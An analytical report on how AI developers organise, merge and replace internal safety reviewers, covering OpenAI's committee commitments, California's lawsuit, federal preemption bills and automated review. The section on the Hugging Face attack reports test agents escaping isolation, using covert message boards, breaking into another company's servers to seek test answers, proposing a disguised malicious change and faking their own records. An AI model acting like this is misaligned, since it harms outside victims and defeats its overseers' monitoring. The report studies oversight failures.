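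The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that closed its committee would break a public promise but no law. The promise may still affect what companies do. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, linked the outside assessments it announced in November to its commitments under the Accord. But a company could honour a commitment to outside assessments while dismissing its own reviewers.

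### The committee that OpenAI promised to keep

The strongest legal protection for an AI review body came from a dispute over charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter states a public purpose) under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, but only after OpenAI made a series of promises, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee.

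The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee on the nonprofit's board. It also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings. On safety issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. Unlike the Safety Advisory Group, the committee therefore has the power to stop work.

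OpenAI can't easily abolish the committee's power over releases. The memorandum states that the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. If OpenAI took the power away, the attorney general could go to the San Francisco Superior Court and argue that the company had broken the agreement.

It is less certain whether smaller changes are allowed. OpenAI's nonprofit has to give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so both sides evidently expected some changes might be acceptable. The memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance, although it requires at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the company. It also doesn't give the attorney general a veto over the committee's powers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes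 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

The memorandum protects the committee's powers better than it protects its members. It names Zico Kolter as the chair at the time of the restructuring, but it doesn't stop the nonprofit's board from replacing him. That board overlaps almost entirely with the company's. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named one.

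The committee may also lack staff. The memorandum requires the company to provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two. But the campaign found no public evidence that anyone is employed to help the committee, whose members work part-time. It also reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his testimony is weak evidence of how he sees the committee.

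The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's influence than an organisation chart, although the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

None of these terms protects the employees who do the testing. The memorandum doesn't mention the Preparedness team or the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI could disperse both without changing the committee's authority. The committee's part-time directors could still halt a dangerous model, but they would have fewer people to warn them about it.

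| Instrument | Does it prevent removal or merger? | Who must hear of the change? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only while the company's own framework requires the review function | The public, within 30 days of a material change to the framework |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | It discourages putting reviewers under research or product heads, and somebody must provide assurance | The AI Office, within five business days of a confirmed update |
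| State duties to publish plans and report incidents, as in New York | No | The public, if the published plan describes the function |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No | Nobody has a legal right to be told |
| OpenAI's undertakings of 2025 | Largely, for the Safety and Security Committee; not for staff teams | The attorneys general, in advance |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack its AI agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company as defendants. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks.

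The state makes two legal claims. It argues that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state reasons that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

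The complaint's most relevant allegation for internal review is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The opening paragraphs blame a culture of putting growth and speed before safety, but don't mention the reorganisations of OpenAI's safety teams. SB 53 is not one of the two statutes on the title page.

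If the consumer-law claim succeeds, it could affect other developers too. A company that tells customers an independent team checks every model, and then dissolves the team, might be making a misleading statement even if no AI law required the team. The company would have to correct its public descriptions whenever it reorganised. It might respond by describing its safety work more vaguely, as it might under SB 53.

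The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is the company's own count and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted a violation for each person OpenAI had misled. A court order could matter more than either sum, since a judge could in principle require particular checks before risky tests.

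OpenAI disputes the premise of the suit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. If other companies have the same problem, that might support an argument that the attack was hard to foresee, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI followed its own policies. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when the suit was reported.

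### A federal law that could override the states

Congress could replace much of this state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a similar measure to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on how companies develop AI for three years and move the main duties of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws to the federal level. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether they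 were following it. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a company that failed to comply could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Audits of this kind could expose an unannounced decline, which a published plan can't do alone. If the plan promised a review of every release and half the reviewers' posts were vacant, an auditor who asked for the reviews could find that some were missing. But an auditor who checks compliance with a plan would have nothing to report if the company had already removed the review function from the plan. The developers would also choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that led to many false reports in Gujarat even though auditors there had to be certified. A central body that assigned and paid the auditors would remove the worst of this conflict of interest.

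The draft had not become law by December 2026. By then, Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws less strict than its own rules, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats had won majorities in both houses in November, so the new Congress may prefer her version. If her version passed, California could keep any stricter rule, including one that protected review teams.

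Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, a strong critic of it, would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. The federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin acknowledges that, without such limits, officials hostile to a company could misuse the power to extract political concessions. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law.

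A company could wait for such an order to expire. The government would also need to know about the danger before it could go to court, and much of the early evidence would come from the developer's own tests. A law that made outside intervention this difficult would therefore leave the public more dependent on reviewers whom the developer could still reassign.

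## How AI developers have reorganised their safety teams

Developers have already reassigned many safety staff, but press coverage often doesn't distinguish teams that checked releases from teams that never did. The Next Web called the reported end of OpenAI's Preparedness team the third time the company had disbanded a safety team, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most valuable work as well as people.) Only Preparedness tested models before release, while Superalignment researched how to control future AI systems and AGI Readiness gave policy advice.

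The table covers the main cases. The details of the first three come from press reports and company statements of the time.

| Team | Date | Task | Did it review releases? | Where its duties went | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Helping designers apply Microsoft's AI principles | Partly, as an adviser to product teams | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI | It had added staff for this work elsewhere |
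| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Finding and reducing harms from Meta's AI | Partly | Mostly the generative AI product group | To bring staff closer to product development |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Early 2024 | Checking projects against Google's AI principles | Yes | Mostly the trust and safety department | To strengthen and expand the work |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | No | Other research teams | To integrate the work into its research |
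| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Research and advice on preparing for AGI | No | Several teams, including Mission Alignment | None in the message to staff |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | No | Other teams | Routine reorganisation |
| OpenAI, safety teams | July 2026 | Testing models, building safeguards and other safety work | Yes, among other duties | The same teams, under a head of research and safety | Faster training and harder coordination |
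| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026, disputed | Assessing catastrophic risks | Yes | Separate leads for each subject | OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

### The older cases

Google's Responsible Innovation team is the clearest example of a review function among the older cases. Google moved most of the team's members to the department that handles abuse of its services. That department doesn't build the products under review, so the reviewers may have lost little independence, although their reviews then had to compete for attention with the department's other work.

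Meta dispersed its team, moving most members to the group that was building its generative AI products. Microsoft dismissed its Ethics and Society team but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules. Microsoft's product teams still had rules to follow, but they lost specialists who had helped them apply those rules to particular designs.

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. According to a Fortune report cited by The Obsolete Newsletter, the team never received the computing power. The team therefore lacked resources well before OpenAI dissolved it, and an outsider who watched only the organisation chart would have noticed the problem too late.

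Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the researchers who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that by his count only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024. That figure mostly measures research staffing. Reviewers get many of their test methods from researchers, but OpenAI could have lost all the people who left without cancelling any release checks. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought that the field exaggerated the danger from AI, so they would presumably have considered the loss less serious.

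OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, resigned in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. According to his farewell message, reprinted by The Obsolete Newsletter, the team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist, the other members joined various teams, and Brundage was helping to transfer some projects to the new Mission Alignment team.

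OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reports that OpenAI had described the team as working to keep its systems safe and trustworthy. Neither article mentions the team checking releases. Any project that passed from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment needed a third team within a year and a half. OpenAI has not published a list of these projects, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped any of them.

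### The July merger

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported a change at OpenAI that affected reviewers much more directly. According to Zeff's article, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously a vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told colleagues the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese.

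Chen said the reason was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. "We have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before," he wrote. He separately told Wired that safety work should be integrated with the development of the most advanced models and have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is essentially the case for integration described earlier, and the faster schedule strengthens part of it. If a company releases a model every month instead of every two months, a fixed delay for each review adds up to twice as many days a year, and engineers have less time to act on a late warning. But a review team of the same size would also have half as long for each review, and better coordination would have to save a lot of time to make up for that. In the passages Wired quoted, Chen did not promise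 more reviewers or more computing power for tests.

His argument also supports regular contact between the two groups more strongly than it supports a shared manager. Safety staff could attend early design meetings and still report to someone outside research. Under the new arrangement, a dispute between safety staff and Glaese's researchers would go first to Glaese, who is responsible for both, and the chief executive might hear only her conclusion.

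Glaese, the reviewers' new boss, also oversees OpenAI's research. Bank regulators object to a reviewer answering to a manager of the work under review, whether or not that manager also sells the product. With the merger, OpenAI would also lose the presumption in its favour under the EU's Code of Practice unless another executive monitors its risks. However, Glaese's background is in alignment, so she may care more about safety than a typical research manager. OpenAI's product teams also report to someone else, co-founder Greg Brockman. If he controls launch dates, Glaese isn't the person with the strongest reason to hurry.

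The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. It also reports the critics' main objection, that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. OpenAI's reviewers had little formal power because they could only recommend a delay, but the merger could make them less willing to recommend one.

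### What OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about

The Preparedness team had already changed several times before the August dispute, which received much of the attention. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post around March 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who explained at the time that the company had brought all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work across several teams.

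Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) had described a single Preparedness team that identified, forecast and measured catastrophic risks. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of the technical work under its Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, about ten months after Candela had left. Scandinaro held the post for about five months before moving to a narrower job on the risks of self-improving AI.

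In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that it had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its story and wrote that Scandinaro's departure from the post was understood to be the only change. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. As of that update, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

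Neither side disputes that Scandinaro no longer leads the team or that different people now lead different subjects. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists and whether anything changed apart from its leader. Both could be partly right. If OpenAI had already spread the work across several teams in April 2025, removing the head in 2026 might look like the end of the team to one employee and a routine personnel change to another.

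OpenAI's statement also does not explain whether the three leads have to agree on a joint assessment of each model, or who would notice a danger that arises only from a combination of abilities. Jain could look for such dangers herself. A head of safety with three subject leads is similar to the central office in the earlier hypothetical reorganisation. But if the leads and their testers spend most of their time on the research groups' priorities, the arrangement would be closer to the plan that lost 440 days of testing a year.

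Even if OpenAI is right about Preparedness, its July decision to place Jain under an executive who also leads research matters more. If she still reports to that executive, everyone who reports to her is part of the merger, whatever their team is called.

### The attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was reorganising, its models were escaping from their test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a series of cybersecurity tests on several models. One model, built only for internal research, was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents, which could use tools and take a long series of actions without a person directing each step. The company had tried to isolate them from the internet and, in most cases, from each other.

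On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that stored software packages. Agents then used the server as a message board and found ways to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server, and the security staff who responded the next day did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, before testing resumed.

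By 8 July the agents had created another message board. On 11 July some of them broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently while looking for the answers to their test questions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models four days later and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that two independent research organisations published findings on the same day as OpenAI's full report in August.

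OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the attack. The failure resembles the missing problem reports before the loss of Challenger. A separate review team would have helped only if the employees who noticed the messages in May had told the team, or if the team had been looking for such behaviour itself.

It would also have needed the right to examine research models. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a review triggered by a proposed launch might never have covered it. The Preparedness Framework has some rules for models in development and for large-scale internal use, but the Safety Advisory Group's regular duties mostly concern deployments.

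The tests were part of OpenAI's safety work, meant to find out what safeguards the models needed. They ran with weaker protections than OpenAI's public products and without the software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is probably somewhat generous.

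The design of the test may have made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Someone who hadn't designed the test might have asked what agents should do when they got stuck. Evaluators' work also needs to be reviewed by others, especially when they remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

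The attack also raised the question of who decides whether a model has crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. At the time, OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as a "High" cybersecurity risk, one level below "Critical". Under its framework, a model can reach Critical by carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also raised the possibility that the threshold required a more serious flaw, such as one giving an attacker deep control of an operating system. Because reasonable people can disagree about such a case, it matters whether the person deciding also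 wants the research to continue.

### Why the order of events proves little

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for models it planned to release and held back its largest planned training run. These events overlapped with the reorganisation.

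| Date in 2026 | Changes to safety teams and procedures | Events involving the models |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | – | An internal team notices the agents' messages and internet access |
| 5 July | – | Security staff respond to the server crash |
| 10 July | Wired reports the merger and Heidecke's departure | An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials with others |
| 11 July | – | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
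| 21 July | – | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the disputed report | – |
| Early August | – | OpenAI slows work on Astra |
| 26 August | OpenAI announces clearer rules on who can stop a run | OpenAI publishes its report on the attack |

The dates don't support blaming the attack on the reorganisation. OpenAI failed to act on the May warning about six weeks before Wired reported the merger, and the alleged end of Preparedness came after the attack was over. An earlier decline in Preparedness might have contributed, since it was already on its third head, but there is no public evidence that a longer-serving head would have heard about the message board.

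The missed warning shows that the old arrangement failed at least once, but not that the merged one would have done better. Bringing safety staff closer to researchers might have helped someone recognise what the agents were doing, but it might also have let people who wanted a training run to finish decide whether to interrupt it.

The August slowdown is also weak evidence that OpenAI's review survived intact. After a public attack on another company and letters from members of Congress, executives had reasons to be cautious no matter who advised them. If, for example, a developer with strong internal review would have slowed down in those circumstances 95% of the time, and one with weakened review 80% of the time, the slowdown would be only about 1.2 times as likely under strong review as under weakened review.

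Some of the evidence about Astra may also date from before the end of July. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The Next Web suggested that a named team was responsible for this judgement under the old structure, but the framework assigned it to the Safety Advisory Group and ultimately to the chief executive or a deputy. The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. A written rule like this can restrain a company for some time after the people who wrote it have left, as long as someone still measures whether the model has reached the threshold.

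The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. This would be a useful test of the company's honesty, but outsiders would learn only about dangers that somebody had found. To learn whether reviewers now miss more, OpenAI would have to compare how many planned tests they completed before and after the merger, or hide known flaws in test models as described earlier.

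### Leike, Robinson and their critics

When Jan Leike resigned in 2024, he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." His team's missing computing power gives this criticism some support. He went on to join Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he had already made the criticism by then, and he knew the team's resources better than almost anyone. His complaint was more about the company's priorities than its reporting lines, so moving safety staff to a different manager might not have satisfied him.

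In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes at length. Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that an ordinary human error can't cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe.

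David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, gave NPR the example of a mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box before a flight, a mistake that other checks in aviation should catch (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI had succeeded by releasing products and learning from the results, an approach he thought had worked well for chatbots but was no longer safe for agents that act in the world. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage and secure.

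Robinson could describe only the colleagues he had met, and OpenAI may employ safety engineers he didn't know. But he wrote the company's main safety framework, so he would probably have met any who had much influence on it. Joshua Achiam, formerly head of Mission Alignment, agreed that AI companies had not adopted enough of the professional practices of other fields. He called the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that methods suitable for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

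An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon defended learning through release, calling it a massive success. He argued that if further progress proves too dangerous, the company will have learned this by releasing models gradually. Brundage replied that he still favoured learning things that only real use can teach, but objected to companies releasing products with flaws they already knew about. A separate reviewer is well placed to catch releases with known flaws, because she doesn't need to predict a new danger. She only has to insist that someone with authority decide whether the flaw is acceptable.

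The industries Robinson admires also have mixed records. Boeing had a large unit of engineers acting for the regulator, and reforms that each seemed sensible at the time left the Royal Air Force without a chief engineer. Extra layers of review help little if they fail for the same reason. An AI developer that copied only the number of checks would miss some of those industries' best practices, such as finding a new owner for every safety duty before a reorganisation.

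Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI needed these practices but thought they would not be enough for AI systems more capable than people. Robinson partly shares this view. He told another interviewer that alignment is a scientific problem nobody knows how to solve, and his essay called for new science before companies build much more capable models. Better review can't solve that problem, but it can reveal that a company is about to rely on a method that doesn't work.

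### Three dismissals

In the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They worked mainly on research, so their dismissal did not close a review function. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI later said this technique could have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack.

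A second article by thezvi, quoting The Wall Street Journal, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the company's trust. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers believed the stated reasons were a pretext for dismissing them over their advocacy.

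The public evidence is inconclusive. All three researchers had recently criticised the direction of AI development in public, which fits their account, but an employee who speaks out about safety may also have broken a legitimate confidentiality rule. OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence for either side, because the company may have legal reasons for withholding them, and a company that had invented a pretext would also have reason to stay vague. Mowshowitz acknowledged the possible legal reasons, though he noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

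Someone independent of the managers who made the decision could examine the evidence without publishing it. The researchers sent an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, so the board's Safety and Security Committee knows about the case and could ask to see the investigation. Banking rules require this kind of outside review when a bank removes its head of risk, but they wouldn't cover ordinary researchers.

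The letter's three main requests were that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and support open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed. OpenAI acted on the first request in November, when it announced the embedded assessments. Its support for open discussion is harder to verify. The researchers also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. Such rules would help reviewers whatever the truth about the dismissals, because an employee who doesn't know what she may show an assessor will probably show less than the company allows.

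### The review bodies that remain

At OpenAI, Jain's teams do the testing, and their results go to the Safety Advisory Group. The executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee are above the group. In May, OpenAI (2026) said in its Frontier Governance Framework that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, executives appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Executives can also act without the group, which doesn't have "the ability to 'filibuster'".

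As a small check, the framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. If the summary is detailed enough, a tester who believes that a finding was lost as results were reported to more senior staff could use it to find out.

The advisory group's leadership is less clear. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in April 2025, when terms lasted a year, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that she left the company in July 2026. If she was still the chair, OpenAI lost the heads of its safety systems, Preparedness team and advisory group within weeks of one another. A person familiar with the wider departures told Axios that they were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That may be true of some executives, but someone still has to take over their duties.

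After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when employees must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is an improvement on having a group that can only recommend a delay. But the pause rule applies only to behaviour that the monitoring software flags, so it won't help a biologist who thinks a launch test was too easy.

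Anthropic relies more heavily on a single senior person. Versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from 2024 and 2025 required a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy, approve relevant training and release decisions with the chief executive, and handle reports that the company had broken its own rules. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the role in 2024. He had the authority to stop a release, but he also helped lead the research under review. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these duties may have changed. Its team for testing the company's alignment methods, described earlier, provides a more specialised check but lacks the officer's authority over releases.

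Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind was to send plans for dealing with dangerous abilities to committees such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council in Google's trust and safety department. A council from another part of Google could provide a useful second opinion if its members have the technical knowledge to disagree with DeepMind's researchers.

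A reorganisation in August 2026 may have altered these arrangements. According to Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day leadership of DeepMind to become its chair, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. Kavukcuoglu was already responsible for developing Gemini, Google's main AI model, and building it into the company's products. Any DeepMind reviewers who report to him now have a boss whose main job has been getting Gemini into use.

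Google also told staff that some teams would move from DeepMind to the parent company. Reuters did not identify the teams, and Google declined to answer its questions about the structural changes. If the teams included safety reviewers, those reviewers might gain distance from the people who build Gemini but lose access to the developers' work.

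## Replacing internal reviewers with software or outside assessors

A developer can move its reviewers to another department, where they still do the work, or replace them with software or an outside assessor. Software and outside assessors can run tests, but it is harder to hand over a review team's other duties, which include setting danger thresholds, judging results, recommending holds and tracking executives' promises.

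### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements.

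Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new or complicated issues, and that it was auditing the software's decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for some sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and, according to press reports, told staff that automated reviews had reduced the need for manual ones.

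A 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) limits how far Meta can automate its privacy reviews. Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document its decisions. The chief executive and designated compliance officers must certify compliance to the FTC, and an outside assessor examines the privacy programme every two years. Software can therefore do much of the reviewing, but named people remain answerable for it. The settlement concerns privacy, so it does not put the same limit on automating AI safety reviews.

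For routine changes, the plan makes sense for the same reasons that software companies drop their approval boards. Its weak point is the questionnaire, because the software will miss any defect that the engineers don't know about, however well it applies the rules. For example, if the engineers don't know that a safeguard fails in Welsh, they will answer honestly that they have tested their safeguards, and the software will approve the launch.

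### AI models as reviewers

Software that examines the product directly avoids this problem. An AI model can read another model's answers or recorded actions far faster than a person can, which is useful because one test can now produce more text than any team could read.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gave AI reviewers a difficult job. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both non-profit research organisations, examined the records of about 1,300 agents. Most records were very long and the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the material and pick out passages for them to check.

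The investigators could not have done the inquiry in that time without the AI reviewers, but the reviewers were often wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. When the investigators searched for agents that had faked parts of their own records, for example by disguising which command they had run, the software found 96 but missed the agent that had set up the message board. Wijk and colleagues believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

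A developer should measure the error rate of such a search before relying on it, which it could do by having people read a random sample of the records the software had passed. If they read 100 of the roughly 1,200 unflagged records and found three fakes, the software had probably missed about 36, or more than a quarter of all the fakes.

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors also favored the agents it was reviewing, as it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to check, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

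About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The episode doesn't prove that shared training made the reviewer lenient. To test this, someone would have to give the same records to another company's model and compare the results.

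Broader research suggests that even an AI reviewer from another company may share many of the reviewed model's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Both studies used tasks much simpler than a safety review, so their figures can't be used directly in the earlier formula for correlated misses. But the studies are good evidence against assuming that an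 AI reviewer's misses are independent of the mistakes of the model it reviews.

Unlike an employee, software can't be influenced by the offer of a promotion. But a manager who controls the software can raise its alert threshold or remove a slow test, and he may find this easier than persuading a reviewer, who could object. A developer that automates its checks should therefore give control of the settings to someone who isn't responsible for the launch, just as it would give a reviewer a separate boss.

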